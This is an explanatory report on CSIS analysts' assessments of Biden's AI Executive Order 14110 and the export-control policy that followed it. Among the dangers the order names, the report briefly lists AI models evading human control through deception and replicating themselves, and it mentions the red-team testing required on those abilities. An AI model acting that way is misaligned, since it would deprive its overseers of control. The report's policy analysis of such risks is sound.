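# CSIS analysts' assessments of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

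## The order and the CSIS analysts who assessed it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It was the first US measure to require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, began writing about the order the week Biden signed it and were still discussing it after the revocation.

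### Legal form

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. Congress does not vote on it. It has the force of law, but only within powers that Congress has already granted, a limit that James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank pointed out in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, CSIS's first commentary on the subject. Biden could therefore direct the Secretary of Commerce to use an authority that a statute already contained, but he could not create a new one or appropriate money for his agencies. They had to act "within existing resources and authorities", as *Action on AI*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, put it.

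A later president can cancel an executive order by signing another. Trump revoked Order 14110 with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which also rescinded many of Biden's other measures, as the law firm Wiley explained two days later in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Trump had promised the revocation in his campaign, as Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*. Revocation withdraws the instructions to agencies, but what happens to projects they have already started is a separate question, which Wiley also addressed.

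Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the statutory authority for requiring reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing facilities. The 1950 law lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a study published by Marine Corps University, traces the act's growth into a broader tool of industrial policy and finds that it has been used inconsistently. Whether it covers AI reporting was disputed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Biden had taken "a 1950s law meant to encourage production" and turned it into a regulatory edict, according to Tech Policy Press' *One Year Into Biden's AI Order, Will a New President Change Course?*. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development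 and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the purpose of the reports as to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The drafters seem to have anticipated the objection, since this wording presents the collection of safety information as a matter of supply, the DPA's traditional concern.

The second statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide control over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden invoked an existing emergency, declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, to address foreign customers' use of American cloud services.

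The two routes differed in speed as well as legal basis. Commerce had 90 days to require the reports under the DPA. It also had 90 days to propose regulations for the cloud companies, but these would not be binding until the agency made them final.

### What the order contained

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and sets out eight principles, covering the safety of AI systems, competition, workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Danielle Dougall and James Ostrowski (2024) summarised its instructions one by one for the legal site Lawfare in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* The instructions include faster visas for AI researchers, guidance on whether an inventor may use AI and still get a patent, a study of AI's effects on the labour market, and up to $2 million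 from a small-business fund. Much of this has little to do with the most powerful models. The parts that do are mostly in section 4, the longest section, which covers safety and security.

Several of the order's duties depend on the term *dual-use foundation model*, which means a very large, broadly capable AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to carry out attacks; and evading human control through deception. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to do these things, or if its developer has tried to keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities, for example by training the model to refuse.

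Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed on three subjects. The first was their training activities and how they protected the training process against intruders. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how the company guarded them. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. The third was the results of *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, developers had to report any testing they had done on certain named dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

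The order also required reports on hardware. Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large *computing cluster* had to disclose its existence, location and computing power, even if that person or organisation did not build models. Such a cluster is a set of linked AI chips in one data centre with enough power to train a leading model. Biden left it to Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, and set provisional thresholds to apply until it did.

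The rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have reached customers abroad. A US provider would have had to tell Commerce when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and identify that person. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the rules by renting through a reseller.

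The order's biological safeguards address the worry that someone could design a pathogen with AI's help and then buy the genetic material for it. The order directed the White House science office to draw up a framework under which companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules would screen customers and their orders. It only encouraged sellers to take part, but it required agencies that fund life-sciences research to make buying from suppliers who follow the framework a condition of funding. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how far AI might help in making weapons of mass destruction, and the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.

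The order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, finance and communications systems, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. The Treasury was to publish advice for banks. The Pentagon and Homeland Security were also each to run a pilot project that used AI to find and repair weaknesses in government software.

Section 4 ends by directing the president's national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to lead the drafting, within 270 days, of a National Security Memorandum (NSM) on military and intelligence uses of AI, uses that much of the order did not cover. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024 as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Allen and Goldston explain in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum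 on AI Explained* that it introduced a different term, *frontier model*, for a general-purpose AI system near the best performance of its time. The term covers many of the same models as the order's *dual-use foundation model*, which is defined by the harm a model could do rather than by its performance.

CSIS analysts often discuss the order alongside *export controls*, a separate set of rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries. The controls discussed here mainly cover advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them and was also to collect the reports the order required. The main controls on chips for China date from October 2022, a year before the order.

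### CSIS and its analysts

CSIS is a private, tax-exempt institution that calls its research nonpartisan. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a CSIS report on chip exports, carries a notice on its last page that "CSIS does not take specific policy positions" and that the views in the publication belong solely to the author. CSIS therefore has no institutional view of Executive Order 14110, and a newspaper that refers to "CSIS's view" is reporting what one or two people there think. The institution's silence on a provision doesn't imply approval or disapproval.

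The notice matters because CSIS staff disagree with one another. In July 2025 CSIS published *Experts React* (Girishankar and colleagues, 2025), a set of separately signed responses to Trump's AI Action Plan. Lewis welcomed the plan and called the removal of regulatory obstacles to data centres indispensable. Leslie Abrahams, of the energy programme, called it misguided to put the speed of energy construction for AI above everything else, and warned that households would pay for it.

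The analysts worked in three parts of CSIS. Lewis was a senior vice president and director of the Strategic Technologies Program when he wrote about the order in 2023. Benson directed the Project on Trade and Technology and was a senior fellow with the Scholl Chair in International Business. Frank was a senior fellow at the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which CSIS later renamed the Wadhwani AI Center. All three have since left those posts, though Lewis remains a non-resident adviser. Matt Pearl, who was directing the Strategic Technologies Program by early 2025, wrote about the order's revocation.

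Gregory Allen directed the Wadhwani center for most of the time the order was in effect and has commented on it more often than any other CSIS analyst. He wrote with two research associates, Georgia Adamson and Isaac Goldston, and was the founding host of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. Barath Harithas, a senior fellow in the Economics Program and the Scholl Chair, came to the subject from trade policy.

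Allen announced his departure from CSIS on 16 April 2026, in a podcast episode recorded with Aalok Mehta, his successor as host. Mehta had become director of the Wadhwani AI Center in November 2025, as CSIS (2025) announced, and first presented the podcast on 28 May 2026. Lauryn Williams is deputy director of the Strategic Technologies Program under Pearl. Neither Mehta nor Williams assessed the order from CSIS while it was in force, because Mehta had not yet joined and Williams, according to CSIS, worked in the White House cyber office from 2022 to 2024 and at the Pentagon until January 2025. Their comments from CSIS therefore come with hindsight. Both also have earlier loyalties that readers may want to know about. Williams served in the administration that issued the order, and Mehta, according to CSIS, had led US policy at OpenAI and responsible AI policy at Google, two of the companies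 with the most to report under it.

### The main texts and conversations

- Week of 30 October 2023, written commentary: Lewis, Benson and Frank on the order itself.
- 30 January 2024, report: Allen and Adamson (2024), in *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, on the AI policy of the past year and the questions for the next. CSIS thanks the Wadhwani Foundation for making it possible.
- 21 March 2024, conversation: CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), Allen with Alan Davidson of the Commerce Department, whose agency was consulting the public, as the order required, on models with freely available weights.
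- 31 July 2024, conversation: CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Allen with Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute.
- Autumn 2024, written commentary in question-and-answer form: Allen and Goldston on the NSM.
- 9 December 2024, conversation: CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Allen with Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI.
- 13 January 2025, conversation: CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast in which Allen and his colleague Andrew Schwartz discuss Biden's last major rule on chip exports.
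- 27 January 2025, conversation: a podcast episode from CSIS on Trump's first week, with just under nine minutes on the repeal of the order.
- Early 2025, written commentary: Pearl, in CSIS's *Trump's Moves to Modernize U.S. Technology Policy*.
- February 2025, report: Harithas on the same chip rule.

Only the first of these is entirely about the order, and its authors had at most a few days to study the 36 pages. The rest discuss the order in connection with the memorandum, the chip rules or the change of president. In the conversations with Davidson, Kelly and Buchanan, only Allen's remarks count as a CSIS analyst's assessment. All three guests were officials of the administration that had issued the order, so their answers are the government's account of its own work.

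## CSIS on the reporting duties for AI models and computing clusters

The reporting duties in section 4.2 take up about one of the order's 36 pages, and CSIS analysts wrote little about them. Lewis, Benson and Frank wrote a paragraph, Allen and Adamson two short passages, and Masao Dahlgren two sentences in a 2024 brief on open AI models. They wrote mostly about red-teaming and very little about the thresholds that determined who had to report.

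### The thresholds

The order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by size, with a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, and partly by dangerous abilities, which a developer can't measure until there is a model to test. The drafters therefore set provisional thresholds based on computing power, which a company can estimate in advance.

Under the Federal Register text, a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order contains no explanation for the gap, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbot models.

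A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Network speed matters because chips exchange results constantly during training, so even a large number of chips could not train one large model efficiently over slow connections. The same figures applied provisionally to cloud providers' reports on foreign customers.

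Nvidia's H100, a leading chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold is therefore:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the cluster achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The time it needs to pass the threshold for a model is:

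10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

These results depend on the assumptions. At 8-bit precision an H100 runs about twice as fast, so 50,000 chips would be enough for a reportable cluster. The order did not specify which precision to use.

A company with 25,000 H100s would have no reportable cluster, but at the same efficiency it could train a reportable model in about 116 days. Much smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold, since 1,000 of these chips would pass 10^23 operations in about three days.

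### Trade secrets and "mission creep"

Lewis, Benson and Frank, in the first CSIS commentary on the order, expected companies to object that sharing test results with the government would leak trade secrets. But they thought the policy would encourage developers "to consider more seriously the net effects of their products". They did not explain how it would do this. Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a training run or block a release, so the effect would presumably have come from developers knowing that officials would read their results.

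The sentence that Lewis, Benson and Frank quote as the order's own wording comes from the fact sheet that the White House published alongside the order, not from section 4.2. It is broader than the legal text on testing, because it says companies would have to share the results of "all red-team safety tests". The order required only results from relevant tests based on official guidance. Until that guidance existed, it required only results from tests on four subjects: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The quoted sentence is also narrower than the order, because it leaves out the security of model weights and the reports on computing clusters. Lewis, Benson and Frank don't mention these or any computing threshold, so their assessment covers only one part of the duty.

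This omission affects the trade-secret argument, because the omitted parts are arguably the more sensitive ones. A description of how a company guards its weights could help a thief more than most test results would. BIS, which was to collect the reports, later promised to keep everything confidential under the DPA. That law forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but it doesn't protect companies from hackers who break into the bureau's systems. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store it.

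According to the commentary, early industry reaction was mixed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the order, while NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, called it a "red tape wishlist" that would stifle innovation and investment. In this account, NetChoice's complaint was about regulation in general, not leaks.

Lewis, Benson and Frank also saw the reporting duty as part of a growing "mission creep" of the administration's economic security agenda. They meant that the agenda increasingly mixed economic and trade policy with national security, though they added that this approach "may prove prescient over time".

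BIS's legal reasoning later matched their description closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed that September, relied on the DPA's power to survey industry for national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that more capable models could improve their products. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models and how reliable and secure they were. It also needed to know what dangerous abilities commercial developers had found in safety tests, so that it could prepare for adversaries using them.

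In CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, Dahlgren, then a fellow in the Missile Defense Project, called the order's use of the DPA to regulate the commercial AI market "unprecedented". He expected the Pentagon to depend on commercial models and worried that rules reducing the number of companies building them could leave it with fewer suppliers. He was writing mainly about proposals to restrict models with freely available weights, and he did not argue that the reporting duty itself would drive companies out.

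### Who would do the red-teaming

Allen and Adamson were more concerned that companies would do the work themselves. In their January 2024 forecast, they wrote that the order required developers to red-team their products and report the findings before release, "placing the onus on companies to do the heavy lifting". They described a conflict of interest, since companies that help to regulate their own products may not put safety ahead of profit. To illustrate this, they quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who had asked *Financial Times* readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers and that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

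The comparison only partly fits the order. The government was to write the rules, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) producing the testing guidance and Commerce setting the thresholds, but companies were to supply the evidence. Section 4.2 has no procedure for officials to repeat a company's tests, although the DPA allows the government to inspect a firm's records and premises.

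Allen and Adamson's description of the duty also goes further than the text. Until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four named subjects, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The wording for the period after the guidance is less clear and could be read as assuming that companies will do the testing, but nothing in section 4.2 requires it. The section doesn't tie the reports to a model's release either. Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis", including about planned training.

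This weakens the hope that reporting would make developers think harder about their products. If a company must report bad results but doesn't have to look for them, it has some reason to test less. The problem may have been small in practice, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and other leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test products before release, though that promise was voluntary.

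Allen and Adamson's ten questions for 2024 included how third-party red-teaming would work and whether the government could use the findings to keep up with larger and more capable models. Section 4.2 did not require outside testers, so the order left the use of them to the companies. It is still hard to tell whether the government could use the findings this way, because the confidentiality that protects companies also prevents outsiders from seeing what officials learned from the reports.

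### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release announcing the proposed rule.

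Under the rule, a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

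| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | Not specified |
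| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

The faster network speed would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-building condition might have brought in others. Under BIS's rules, companies were to leave out the gains from sparsity when calculating computing speed. Sparsity lets chips skip zeros and can double the speeds that manufacturers advertise. Fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour, would have counted as training.

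The Bureau of Industry and Security added a fourth reporting subject to the order's three, covering other information about safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau presented this addition as required by section 4.2, but the order contains no such item. The category was so broad that officials could have asked about almost anything, including tests a company had chosen not to run.

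BIS expected the paperwork to be light. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate covers only the work of responding to the government, while Allen and Adamson were worried about the work of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

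### The dispute over computing thresholds

In a public comment on the rule, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds' reliance on computing power. Omaar wrote on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Dahlgren, the only writer in these CSIS texts to comment on the order's 10^26 threshold, had a similar doubt. He wrote that such a figure "may incompletely capture" the capabilities that governments want to regulate, and said the same of the European Union's AI Act and a Californian bill.

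The amount of computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. A small model trained on the right data may also be more dangerous in one field than a large general one. The drafters evidently knew this, since they set a separate threshold for biological models.

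The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical. A company knows roughly how many operations it will use before training begins, but the model's dangerous abilities may only emerge afterwards. The number is also hard to dispute, and the threshold exempts small firms because few organisations can afford so many chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule for a broader reason, that it would give BIS valuable information about the state and safety of American AI, and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

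The practical case seems stronger when companies only have to provide information. Reporting a harmless model takes some weeks of staff time, which is tolerable. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and the order addressed that risk by having Commerce update the figures regularly. In September 2024, BIS kept the 10^26 threshold, although it said this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and put off dealing with biological models. The rule would therefore have started by collecting plans for future models, with few if any existing ones to report.

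### The fate of the rule

BIS took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. BIS had not issued a final version by January 2025, when Trump revoked the order that told it to write the rule. There seems to be no public notice of a formal withdrawal.

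No CSIS analyst appears to have published an assessment of the rule, although it was the government's most detailed version of the duty. Neither the survey nor the rule appears in the episode descriptions in the CSIS podcast feed from January to 20 November 2024, though the hosts may have mentioned them briefly. The episode released a week after the announcement was about Europe's AI Act.

At a CSIS event on 9 December 2024, Buchanan told Allen that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". BIS had proposed mandatory quarterly reports three months earlier, but Allen did not follow up on the reporting duties and asked next about the National Security Memorandum.

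## CSIS on national security and the link to export controls

CSIS analysts wrote far more about AI and national security than about the reporting duties. Most of this work concerned measures Biden took alongside the order, particularly the National Security Memorandum and chip controls. Their views on the dangers the order itself addressed appear mainly in the first commentary.

### Existential risk and biological risk

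Lewis, Benson and Frank called the order "levelheaded" because it avoids phrases like "existential risk", which usually means the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They approved of its focus on concrete problems such as security, privacy and discrimination.

CSIS analysts were right that the drafters avoided explicit talk of extinction, but two of the dangers the order names, evading human control and self-replication, are among the reasons people fear it.

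Three months later, Allen and Adamson opened their list of lessons from 2023 with the heading "Existential risk became a mainstream concern for AI governance". They cited a YouGov survey in which 46 per cent of more than 20,000 Americans were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also cited a statement in which over 350 AI experts and executives called the risk a global priority, and the UK AI Safety Summit declaration, whose signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

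This is mostly a difference of emphasis. Allen and Adamson were describing what politicians and the public had come to worry about, while Lewis, Benson and Frank were judging the language of a government directive, and leaders can take a remote danger seriously and still write rules about nearer ones. None of the ten questions Allen and Adamson chose for 2024 is about extinction. The observations do differ in tone, since the first commentary treats the phrase as something a sensible document leaves out. But none of the five authors estimated how likely such a catastrophe was, so they do not clearly disagree on any factual claim.

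Lewis, Benson and Frank took biological risk more seriously. They described the standards for buying synthetic DNA as an important new requirement, in an area that many experts saw as "the most likely near-term risk from AI". They also noted the main weakness of the standards, which applied only to federally funded projects.

The effect might have been wider than that suggests. Suppliers selling to federally funded laboratories would have had to follow the screening framework, and their private customers would presumably have faced the same checks. But a buyer could still have found a supplier abroad, or one that did not sell to federally funded laboratories. The commentary stressed international cooperation on this point, as it did for much of the order.

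### The National Security Memorandum

Biden's order covered many kinds of AI, including systems that sort job applicants or recommend medical treatment. The memorandum he issued a year later was much narrower. Allen and Goldston wrote that it "mostly ignores" the AI technologies of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition and recommendation engines, and focuses on frontier models. They explained that the older systems tended to do one job each.

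Biden's military AI policy also included a broader companion framework, published the same day, that applied to all AI systems in national security agencies. It banned some uses, including removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It set minimum safeguards for other risky uses, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive them under certain conditions.

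The memorandum also expanded the role of the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced two days after Biden signed the order. The institute became the government's "primary point of contact" for companies on testing. Within 180 days it was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release and to write guidance on the risks of dual-use foundation models. It was also to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

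An unnamed senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. Allen and Goldston, who quoted the official, made the more modest claim that these sections gave the clearest account so far of how AI safety related to national security. The provisions also partly addressed Allen and Adamson's worry about companies testing their own products, because government staff would now run tests themselves, though only when a company agreed.

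When the Biden administration imposed export controls on chips in October 2022, it justified them mainly by the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially in work on weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this did not fully explain the reversal of 25 years of American trade and technology policy. Allen and Goldston argue that the larger reason, which officials had mostly not stated in public, appeared in the memorandum: the United States considered leadership in frontier AI critical and would take extraordinary measures to keep it.

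However, a memorandum from October 2024 is weak evidence of what officials were thinking when they imposed the controls two years earlier. ChatGPT came out the month after the controls, and Allen and Goldston treat its release as the moment when frontier models became so important. Officials may already have had such systems in mind, but Allen and Goldston quoted none of them saying so at the time. Their argument better explains why the government kept and tightened the controls.

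It is also the closest CSIS analysts seem to have come to linking the order with export controls, though only indirectly, through a memorandum that the order called for.

### Investment limits and cloud computing

Lewis, Benson and Frank did not mention export controls, although BIS had tightened the chip rules less than two weeks before the signing. The most closely related measure they mentioned was Biden's executive order of August 2023, which limited American investment in Chinese AI with potential military and intelligence uses. They cited it as an example of Biden relying on executive power because Congress could not agree on legislation, and drew no conclusion from it about policy towards China.

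Allen and Adamson covered the order and the chip controls as separate subjects in the same report. One of their questions for 2024 was whether the United States and its allies could enforce the controls, since the Chinese company Huawei had just released a phone with an unexpectedly advanced chip.

The link between the order and the export controls is clearer in the legal texts, and it concerns cloud computing. The chip controls covered shipments, but BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The order would not have prevented this, but it would have required cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer was training a large model.

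BIS published the draft regulations on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The draft combined Biden's instruction with an earlier one from Trump, who had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office.

Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, explained the proposal in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk (Welch, 2024). A cloud provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run, including how much computing power it used, when it would start and end, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict a customer, or all customers in a country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

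Fist supported the general approach but saw practical problems. The proposal left out the order's computing thresholds and mentioned only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so providers had no clear way to know which training runs to report. A customer rich enough to train a frontier model could also afford shell companies and false documents. A French AI company might not want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to record what it was building.

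Raimondo herself linked the proposal to the chip controls, telling Reuters that because the chips were in American cloud data centres, the government had to think about "closing down that avenue". Allen and Adamson's forecast, published the day after the proposal, does not mention it. BIS does not appear to have finalised the regulations before Biden left office.

### The AI Diffusion rule

Biden's administration went much further on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, with a rule on how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. In the CSIS podcast released that day, Allen called this AI Diffusion rule the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since the controls of October 2022. He described three groups of countries:

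- The United States and 18 close partners, including Canada, Germany and Japan, faced almost no restrictions.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all.
- Every other country could buy the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and another 50,000 if it signed an agreement to separate its AI industry from China's.

Companies could build beyond a country's quota if the US government had approved their security. To get this approval worldwide, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group.

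Allen saw the rule as a "break glass in case of emergency tool". He thought officials had accepted extreme measures because they believed that transformative AI was only a few years away. His main evidence was the recent result of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored about 85 per cent on a reasoning test on which the best models had managed about 5 per cent a month earlier. That result can hardly have prompted the rule, since OpenAI announced it in December and Allen himself said companies had spent the past month complaining about the government's plans. It may have made officials more determined to finish the rule. Allen's concern was that China would develop such AI first, which is quite different from the fear of extinction that he and Adamson had described a year before.

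Harithas noted that the exact quota was 49,901 H100 equivalents, which had to last until the end of 2027. Because BIS measured the quota in total computing power, a country could use it for only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Harithas called this a shrinking cap. The country would get the same computing power with either chip, but its share would look smaller each year as companies elsewhere built larger data centres.

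Harithas described the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set the frontier at 10^26 operations, and a company needed a licence to export the weights of a model above that level unless the developer had published them. Biden's order used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report, though Harithas did not mention the order. The threshold had much greater consequences in the export rule, because a developer above it might need the government's permission rather than only having to report.

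The hardware figures overlap too, because 50,000 H100s could form a reportable cluster under the order at 8-bit precision. A country that put its whole quota into one cluster and ran it at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The quota alone would therefore not have kept countries below the frontier. Whether they stayed below it would also have depended on the other restrictions and on how many users had to share the chips.

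Allen and Harithas disagreed about how those countries would respond. Allen expected many to be pleased because the rule made clear what they had to do to get American chips, and the alternative was "no AI chips". He argued that Huawei could not replace Nvidia because its Chinese manufacturer could process only 20,000 advanced wafers a month and also needed them for phones and laptops. Harithas agreed about the short term, but he thought that telling countries they were "not allowed to try" would cause resentment, and that some would eventually design their own simpler chips and build on China's open models.

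Industry was divided too. Nvidia opposed the rule, while Brad Smith of Microsoft was confident that his company could comply with it. Allen's co-host, Andrew Schwartz, pointed out that Smith is a CSIS trustee.

### Trump and the rule's withdrawal

Allen argued that the rule might survive the change of president. He said that every Biden control on AI and semiconductors had a precedent in Trump's first term. Trump's officials had restricted the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, persuaded the Dutch to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and added the chipmaker SMIC to a trade blacklist in December 2020, after the election. Allen also noted that Trump's choices for secretary of state and national security adviser, Marco Rubio and Mike Waltz, favoured a hard line on China, and that the rule rewarded companies for building in America. Harithas went further and predicted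 that Trump would "more likely than not" embrace and expand the rule.

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until mid-May, 120 days after publication, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several partner countries had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

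Harithas's forecast was therefore wrong. Allen had been more careful, giving no probability and warning that Senator Ted Cruz was organising Republican opposition. He was also right that the rule would take effect automatically unless the new administration acted to stop it.

Allen's argument from precedent was weaker. All of his examples were restrictions on China or Chinese companies, while the new part of the Diffusion rule was a quota for most other countries. Trump had done nothing comparable in his first term. The order's cloud provision would have been a better example because it extended an instruction Trump had issued in 2021, but he did not mention it.

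Trump kept the broader policy of denying advanced AI technology to adversaries, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) observed. He did not apply it consistently. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Yet in May it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences under a 2023 rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

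Under the January rule, as under Biden's cloud provision, the government sought to learn who was using American chips remotely. BIS required licence applicants to list any remote users based in China or seven other places, or belonging to companies headquartered there.

### Remote access after the rule of 19 November 2026

Renting chips abroad remained a large gap in the controls. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cited an estimate that these rentals could increase China's computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

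The administration then acted under its existing powers. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A statement from BIS (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers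 than the order's threshold for training runs would have.

The licence requirement applies to the chips and not directly to the cloud service, so Wiley's lawyers think BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access without entirely abandoning it. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

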